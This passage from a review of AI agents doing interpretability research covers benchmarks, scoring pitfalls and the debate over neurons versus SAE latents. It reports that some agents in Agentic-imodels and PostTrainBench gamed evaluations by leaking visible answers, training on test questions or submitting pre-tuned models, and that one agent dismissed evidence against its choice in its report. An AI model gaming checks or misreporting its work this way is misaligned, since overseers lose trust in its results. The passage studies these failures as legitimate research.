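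The researchers then proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They swapped the weights of every pair of heads in a circuit and used the size of the change as a distance between the two. A good grouping puts heads that are close together into the same group. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette score is the average over heads of

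$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and ranges from −1 to 1. The table shows the results for the five tasks tested this way.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean | One request, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
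| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups were better than random ones on every task and worse than the published ones. The score is useful evidence because it comes from the network's behavior, and memorized descriptions can't directly raise it. But the test evaluates only the grouping, so an agent could group the heads correctly and describe every group wrongly without lowering its score. The score would also be easy to optimize without understanding anything. The acronym circuit has eight heads, which can form only 4,140 groupings, so a short program could try them all. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

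Researchers can also get around memorization by using networks whose workings are known but which nobody has published an analysis of. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small transformers that earlier researchers had trained to follow known programs. Agents had to assign each of 163 components one of five roles and describe what it does. The best agent chose the right role for 79% of the components, while always choosing the most common role would have been right for 44%. Its descriptions scored only 0.58 out of 1, and no agent's descriptions scored above 0.59.

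The stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fit their observations, then failed when testing those hypotheses. Their plans were incomplete, their code didn't run, or they left hypotheses unresolved. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code succeeded. These agents did learn something about the circuits, but the simplest score, based on a choice among five roles, overstates their understanding.

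### Searching a fixed dictionary

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on both when the latent they choose fires and what it does. An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, and has to find the best latent for it among the 131,072 in a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma-2-9B. It can write texts and see which latents they activate. The benchmark compares its choice with a reference latent that experts selected from the same SAE. Tan and colleagues tested ten agents on 20 concepts, three times each.

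Selectivity measures how well the latent's activity separates texts that express the concept from others, including confusable ones such as English texts about the Portuguese language:

$$\text{selectivity} = 100 \times \max(0,\ 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$$

For steering, the researchers add the latent's decoder direction to the activations while the model answers unrelated prompts. A language model rates from 0 to 4 how strongly each answer expresses the concept. If $T$ is the average rating with the latent, and $T_0$ is the higher of the averages with no intervention and with a random direction,

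$$\text{steering} = 100 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{T - T_0}{4}\right)$$

The best agent on selectivity scored 92.9, close to the reference latents' 98.9. On steering, the best agent scored 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the reference latents. This means the agents' latents raised the rating by at most 1.3 points, while the reference latents raised it by 2.3.

These agents had no steering tool during their search and had to choose a latent from its activity alone, so the result doesn't show that they neglected causal tests, as the agent of Parkhamchuk and Payne did. Some of the reference latents came from a public list of latents for steering, which probably gave them an advantage. The gap is still good evidence that a latent can separate texts almost perfectly and have little effect on what the model writes.

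In some searches, the agents wrote near-miss texts, which standard explanation scores do not use. Looking for a "cat" latent, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that fired at a strength of 33 on sentences about cats. It then wrote sentences containing "copycat" and "catalytic converter", saw strengths of 44 and 25, and rejected the candidate because it concluded that the latent detected the letters "cat". It later chose the same latent as the experts.

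At other times agents collected the right evidence and misread it. For Portuguese, the same model submitted a latent that had fired more strongly on one of the model's own English sentences (4.5) than on the Portuguese version (3.8). Steering with that latent had no effect. GLM-5.2, looking for descriptions of clinical symptoms, chose a latent that fired at 70 on a medical history containing no symptoms, and dismissed that activation as negligible in its report.

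The steering score can also be high for a poor result, because it has no penalty for garbled text. For real estate listings, the agent Kimi K3 chose a broader latent than two of its rivals and got a better steering score, but the share of garbled outputs rose from 32.5% to 52.5%.

Every agent had to submit one latent from the SAE it was given, and could not answer that the SAE had no suitable latent or had split the concept in the wrong place. The reference answer came from the same SAE, so a perfect score would mean that the agent searches as well as an expert, regardless of the SAE's quality.

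### Models written for a language-model reader

In *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), agents changed the model being explained. They wrote programs that fit a statistical model to a table of data and print a description of it. The programs were scored on how accurate the model's predictions were and on how often GPT-4o, given only the printed description, could answer questions about the model, such as what it predicts for certain inputs. The second score works much like an automated-explanation score, although the programs don't decompose a neural network.

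The researchers let the agents optimize for 43 of their 200 questions and kept the other 157 hidden. Many of the resulting models did well on both sets. One predicted almost as well as TabPFN, a strong model that is hard to interpret. GPT-4o correctly answered 71% of the hidden questions about the agent's model, compared with 17% for TabPFN.

Several models, most of them from OpenAI's Codex at its highest effort setting, scored well on the 43 visible questions and much worse on the hidden ones. Singh and colleagues read the code of these models and found that some agents had cheated. The models often printed answers to the visible questions as part of the description, which the instructions had forbidden. Without these models, the correlation between visible and hidden scores was 0.65. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers excluded models for having a large gap between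 the two scores.

Agents also game scores outside interpretability. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the organizers of PostTrainBench had to audit its leaderboard again. Agents had built training data around the test questions, trained on the outputs of outside models, and submitted already tuned models instead of the ones they were supposed to train.

Hidden questions revealed which answers were recited, and a further experiment suggests that the better models were useful. Singh and colleagues gave ten of these models to four data-analysis agents and compared the agents' work on 13 data sets with analyses by human experts. Average ratings rose by between 8% and 73%, with the largest gains for the weakest agents. Pointing the agents to existing packages of interpretable models made little difference. However, GPT-4o rated the work, and its answers had also guided the models' design,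 so some of the gain may reflect its rating biases.

In eight of the ten models, the agents had designed the description separately from the predictor. One model prints a single slope for each variable but predicts with a more complicated curve. This is reasonable if the slope is a good summary, and the questions penalize the slope where it gives clearly wrong answers. But a reader who takes the printed equation for the model's real calculation would be mistaken, even when the model scores high on the hidden questions.

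## Whether optimizing these scores at scale would entrench a mistaken ontology

In interpretability, an ontology is the set of basic units researchers use to explain a network, such as neurons, directions or circuits. Many researchers have already switched units once, from neurons to SAE latents. Agents could make a wrong choice of units harder to reverse by quickly producing a lot of work that depends on it.

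### Four premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. The usual scores do not exclude meaningless or wrong decompositions.
2. Agents choose among decompositions and descriptions by score.
3. Later researchers and agents use the winners as tools and as reference answers.
4. The more work depends on a set of units, the more it costs to abandon them.

If all four hold, a mistaken set of units could stay in use long after someone had found good evidence against it.

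There is strong evidence that wrong decompositions can score well, although some scores are poor for the crudest cases. For example, a fully random dictionary reconstructs much worse than a trained one. Optimizing these scores is therefore more likely to entrench a trained dictionary that divides features in the wrong places than a random one.

People choose methods by score, and there is also evidence that agents follow a score when given one. For example, the agent that described latents for Parkhamchuk and Payne kept rewording a description for a tiny gain in score. But its task was to raise that score, and an agent with a broader task might weigh other evidence.

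There are examples of outputs being reused, but most of those outputs came from simple pipelines and human experts, and agents are only starting to contribute. The idea that reuse makes units hard to abandon is a conjecture, and recent history counts against it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, tens of millions of dollars went into the field after the first successes with SAEs in 2023. By 2024 or 2025, teams mapping the same model were getting different results, and the maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection. Researchers then gave up hope that one technique would be enough, despite the money and work already spent. However, people did most of that work, so the episode can't show how a field would behave if agents had produced a hundred times as much.

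### Luck and bias when choosing the best of many

Agents can try far more candidates than people can, which makes two kinds of error worse. One is luck. Suppose $N$ candidate SAEs are equally good and each score includes independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best score then lies above the average by about

$$\text{false gain} = m_N\,\sigma$$

where $m_N$ is 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. With noise of 0.01, the best of 1,000 appears to be an improvement of 0.03, although all the candidates are the same. The false gain grows slowly, and even a million candidates would raise it only to about 0.05.

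The researcher can expose this error by scoring the winner again on new texts with a new seed, where its expected gain is zero. Averaging 25 such scores would reduce the noise from 0.01 to 0.002 and would add little work after a search through 1,000 candidates.

The other error comes from a score that measures the wrong thing. Let $\rho$ be the correlation, across candidates, between the score and true quality, and let $\sigma_Q$ be the standard deviation of true quality. If both are normally distributed, the winner's expected advantage in true quality is

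$$\text{real gain} = \rho\, m_N\, \sigma_Q$$

Noise in the score brings $\rho$, its correlation with quality, closer to zero. More data can undo that effect, but can't move $\rho$ past the correlation that a noise-free score would have with quality. If that correlation is negative, more searching for high scores makes the result worse, and measuring the score more accurately makes it worse still.

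Chanin's audit of SAEBench provides two measured correlations, both from artificial data with known features. The table gives the winner's expected quality in standard deviations above or below the average candidate's.

| Correlation of score with quality | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (invented) | +1.4 | +2.9 |
| 0.3 (invented) | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| −0.03 (TPP, standard setting) | −0.05 | −0.1 |
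| −0.64 (SCR, 500 latents) | −1.0 | −2.1 |

The last two rows extrapolate from only 35 SAEs. The best of 1,000 candidates also may not follow the same trend as ordinary ones, which is a reason to distrust even a score with a positive correlation. Explained variance ranked most designs sensibly in one set of runs on SynthSAEBench, but matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction despite having poor latents. A wider search is more likely to include such an exception, and selecting by score will then pick it.

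Testing on new text would not expose such an exception, because an SAE whose "animal" latent misses dogs has a lower training loss on any text in which dogs are animals. A team could therefore replicate every result on new data and still have the wrong units.

### How units could become hard to leave

Public libraries of labels are the most developed route to entrenchment. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of latents, lets researchers look up a latent without investigating it themselves. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) sorted latents related to storytelling into three groups, Agency, Event and World, based on the researchers' own observations. It then tested whether a simple classifier and the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could recover the groups from Neuronpedia's descriptions alone.

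This is a reasonable use of the library because the groups did not come from the descriptions. But it ties the classification to particular SAE dictionaries, so if later work showed that those SAEs had divided the features wrongly, someone would have to redo the sorting with new latents.

A library can also record the wrong property of a unit. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" in two unrelated cases, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's published automated description covers when it activates but doesn't mention John, so an agent searching such descriptions for the cause of the model's answer would miss this neuron.

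Benchmarks can entrench a particular set of units more directly. Every reference answer in SAEScientist-Bench is a latent from one SAE, so training agents to do well on it would teach them to search that SAE's dictionary. Replacing the dictionary would also make old and new results hard to compare, and researchers may keep a flawed standard to avoid this.

Training explainer models on high-scoring descriptions could carry a scorer's biases into later labels. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's experiment, the scorer rated the phrase "so far" much higher than a fuller description of the same latent. A new explainer trained on the highest-scoring descriptions would learn to leave out the rarer phrases. People who later used its labels from a library would see the short description, with no sign that a fuller one had scored lower. The size of this effect is unknown.

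Agents also make it easier to abandon an established dictionary of features. With automated labeling, a well-funded team can already afford to label a new one. It is harder to restore comparisons with earlier results and to change the habits of people who have learned to think in the old units.

### How readily agents change direction

The selection problem would matter less if agents tended to question their starting assumptions, but AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports some evidence that they don't. Researchers supplied the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers they had written. Frontier agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to write papers of their own, both of which the researchers rejected.

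Both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within a day, often after testing them on poor or synthetic data, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. They got reviews from other AI systems, which raised many of the problems human reviewers later found. In response, the agents added caveats to their existing findings, though each finished with more than half of its API budget unspent.

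An interpretability agent with the same habits could drop a correct rival decomposition after one weak test. It could then spend the rest of its time refining SAE latents and listing their limitations.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that agents had written them. The research team is known for doubting that AI will soon automate research, and it acknowledges that this could bias its work. Its members disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had stuck to their early beliefs. A reader commented that the software around the model, which manages its time and decides when to ask for reviews, may have caused some of the failures.

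Even if an agent keeps assuming the wrong units throughout one project, the mistake might not persist across the field. A research manager can start a new agent with instructions to assume different units, and that agent has no reputation to defend. Agents could therefore be easier to redirect than human researchers, who may have built careers on a method.

### Agents as critics

Agents could make a mistaken ontology easier to abandon. Most papers that propose a new SAE design do not include a full set of null models, partly because researchers get little credit for the work of building and checking them. An agent can write the code for frozen baselines, rerun an experiment with ten seeds, or build a rival decomposition while the researcher does something else. Some controls are already routine. The study of narrative mechanisms compared each set of units it removed with ten random sets of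 the same size, which it describes as common practice.

Agents reduce the labor involved but not the computation, so training SAEs on many randomized copies of a large model would still be expensive. But many useful controls, such as shuffling a decoder or scoring random directions, need no training.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that agents can check interpretability research. It introduces MechEvalAgent, a system of agents that audits a project by running its code, and tests it on 30 projects. Ten were attempts by an agent to replicate a published result, ten were an agent's work on an open question, and ten were written by people.

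The system checks whether a project's conclusions follow from its evidence. It then tries to reproduce the results without access to the report and tests whether the findings extend to a new model or new data. Human experts audited the same projects with the same checklists and took an average of 2.2 hours per project.

The agents agreed with the experts on over 80% of the checks. They caught 67 (77%) of the 87 failures the experts had found and reported 51 more that the experts had missed. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence. In one project, a research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that completes acronyms, while the replication gave 0.72. The research agent had evaluated only some of the examples.

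One version of the system read only the report, and another could read the code but not run it. Both agreed with the experts far less, at about 45% on average. This matters for systems in which a language model reviews another agent's paper, such as the one Lange and colleagues tested, because a reviewer with only the paper can't tell whether the code did what the paper describes.

The 51 extra failures are probably an upper estimate of what the agents add, because Bai and colleagues ran each audit three times and counted a check as failed if any run failed it, which makes false alarms more likely. Each project had only one human expert, and all three experts co-wrote the paper. They did rate the agents' assessments above 4.7 out of 5.

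An audit of this type can usefully find bugs, selective reporting and unreliable results, but it is less suited to catching a score that measures the wrong thing. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, one SAE reconstructed artificial data fairly well but found almost none of the true features. Its code ran correctly and its explained variance would presumably reproduce, so an auditor would object only if the checklist required a comparison with the true features or with a dictionary that had learned nothing.

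### What the critics need from a score

If some agents propose units and others attack them, the attackers need a score that applies to any kind of unit, and most standard SAE scores don't. Neurons reconstruct a layer's neuron activations perfectly because they are those activations. They also agree perfectly between SAE seeds because there is no SAE to train. They may do much worse than latents on L0. None of these results helps decide whether neurons or latents are the better units, so the attackers have to compare them on a common task, such as predicting what happens when someone changes the unit.

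The comparison also needs a null model that the agent proposing the units did not choose. In the fact-editing test in Chanin's audit, the trained SAE beat a shuffled SAE by about twice as much as it beat an edit that did nothing, so an agent looking for a large margin would have reason to report only the comparison with the shuffled SAE. Fixing the null model before the search starts prevents this, as the team that tested SAEs on symbolic matching did when it set a required number of wins in advance.

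Critics must also have an incentive to find failures. An agent that gets credit only for submitting a unit will always submit one. A benchmark could include concepts that have no good latent in the dictionary and give agents credit for reporting that none exists. It could also include a random dictionary among the real ones, without telling the agent, to measure how often the agent confidently describes meaningless units.

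A critic agent adds little if it uses the same score as the agent proposing decompositions. If the optimizer finds a dictionary that scores well because it absorbs general features into specific ones, the critic will confirm the result. The critic needs a test that can reject dictionaries the optimizer's test wrongly passes.

### The return to neurons

A real case of people and agents challenging an established ontology began on 15 October 2026, when the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by its researcher Nick Cammarata. The essay argues that a network's own neurons are already understandable units, so researchers don't need to train a second model to untangle them. It describes running experiments "at agentic scale" to test explanations of neurons, and presents its conclusions as a working hypothesis.

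Cammarata helped create the view he now rejects. A 2020 paper he co-wrote described a circuit in InceptionV1, an image model, in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now writes that no later neuron reads the car back out of that combination, and that he never saw another such circuit. If he is right, the field spent about six years, mostly without agents, working around a problem that rested partly on a misread example. That would support the premise that units are hard to abandon, but it would also show that people can entrench them without agents.

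The essay's best-known figure comes from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audits treat the positive and negative ends of each neuron's activity separately, calling each a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, and that another 7% have two related functions. The remaining 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In smaller samples he examined more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations.

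He adds that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines. He warns against optimizing a single cleanliness score, and kept the figure mainly because early readers wanted a rough number.

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a second estimate, for the older GPT-2 XL. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of its neurons. With modern AI tools, he now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The model is the same and sampling error is only about four percentage points, so the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions to the essay, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

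### What random directions would score

The essay gives no figure for random directions beside its 90%, which makes the 90% hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues that shows why. People looked at sets of sentences that most strongly activated single coordinates of BERT's final layer, and found a pattern in 80% of the sets. They found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences. So the top-activating sentences did have something in common, but this was no evidence that the model's own coordinates were special. One coordinate got three confident and incompatible descriptions, depending on which collection of texts the researchers used.

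This result may not carry over to the neurons in Cammarata's audit. The 2021 study used the coordinates of BERT's output, while the audited neurons sit inside the layers, where the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Each neuron is therefore a step in the computation, unlike a random direction. Finding a pattern is also a looser standard than finding one main job. These are reasons to expect a difference, but measuring it would require a comparison.

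Thresholds matter to that comparison. *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an early study of explanation scores, notes that SAE latents have a learned offset that removes weak activations and much of the noise. The study removed this offset from its learned features to test whether it explained their advantage, and they still scored significantly better than neurons or random directions. A fair test of the 90% figure would also apply the same cutoff to learned features, neurons and random directions, and have a judge rate them without knowing which is which.

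Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) partly did this in Goodfire's technical paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. They used research agents to write descriptions of neurons and included random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons do within circuits.

Using the researchers' descriptions, a language model predicted whether a neuron fires in a passage with 95% accuracy against random text. Comparison with random text does not test whether neurons are the right units, and it seldom exposes a description that is too broad. A second result is stronger evidence. The researchers switched off neurons and had a language model simulate their strong activations from the descriptions. This undid 73% of the damage that the best possible repair could undo. A description that merely names a common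 word could hardly do that unless the neuron's effect depends on that word.

Tigges and colleagues also removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. The same cut in a random basis would probably damage the model much more. Rotating a long activation vector at random makes its entries roughly Gaussian, and the largest 7.8% of Gaussian values hold only about 38% of the squared length, so the cut would discard the other 62%. This sparsity therefore does seem particular to neurons, but it may not come from learning. Each neuron's activation in this model is a product of two numbers, and such products tend to be mostly small with a few large values even when the weights are random. Running the same test on a randomized copy of the model would be the right control.

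### Labels that come after the examples

The essay's leading example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

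A determined search can find a common feature for almost anything. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, Dean Ball imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships. These look unrelated until someone notices that Italy produces them all. Ball invented the neuron to show how a model's categories could differ from ours, but the example also shows how easily a label can come after the fact. Suppose an agent tries 100 labels on a neuron, and each has a 3% chance of fitting the strongest examples by accident. The chance that at least one fits is

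$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 95\%$$

This is luck from selection again, so testing on new examples can expose it. The V-shape label does well on this test because it makes predictions about flames and foxes that a label for cats and cars would not. Mowshowitz quotes another case in which the check was independent of the label. One neuron in a frontier model fired on "pr", on some encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

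Someone who counts cats and cars as two meanings can agree with Cammarata about every image that activates the neuron, so new examples don't settle whether V shapes are the network's unit. The two disagree about which variable later layers use, and only an experiment on those layers can settle that.

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship program, moved in that direction a few weeks later by studying what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports part of Cammarata's case, but it doesn't show that each neuron has only one job, because a neuron could contribute one concept on one input and an unrelated concept on another.

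A companion post tested neurons on practical tasks, using a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose them. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. These comparisons are useful because they measure neurons and trained tools on the same scale, but they can't prove that neurons are the network's true units, since imprecise units can also perform well on practical tasks.

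### Neel Nanda's objections and the choice of texts

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but, as IBTimes UK reports, "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda thinks its definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. On the evidence so far, this criticism seems right about the 90% figure, which depends on a judgment about which people could reasonably disagree. It applies less to the experiments that switch neurons off, because their results don't depend on how one counts meanings.

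According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that even if researchers can understand part of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a dangerous plan only when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Accurate descriptions of each neuron on its own would not reveal this.

Cammarata's partial answer is that explanations constrain one another as more of the network becomes clear, like answers in a crossword. An error in one neuron's description should then conflict with the descriptions of its neighbors. That could help expose wrong units, but agreement between explanations is weak evidence if agents adjust them to fit one another. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in one tiny network, each internally consistent.

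The texts used to judge neurons also limit what the results can establish. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that a main purpose of interpretability was to explain and anticipate unexpected behavior in unfamiliar situations. A neuron that seems to have a clear role on ordinary text may do something else on a strange prompt. Agents could look for such prompts. The agents used by Tigges and colleagues already wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, but they worked from the neurons' descriptions. Finding unexpected roles would require searching for texts that strongly activate a neuron but that its description does not predict.

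*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) proposes rules that would make such disagreements easier to resolve. It favors neither neurons nor learned features. Anyone who reads neurons directly would have to state which inputs they used, what unit they measured the response in, the smallest difference the measurement can detect, and when the reading is valid. Two teams that got 70% and 90% could then at least find out whether they had measured the same thing.

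The neuron revival has not settled whether neurons, latents or curves are the right units. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* emphasizes curved structures, such as loops on which a model arranges the days of the week or the months of the year. A loop takes at least two dimensions, so no single neuron can represent it. Goodfire has also published an atlas of neurons alongside the technical paper, which other researchers can build on before the question of units is settled.
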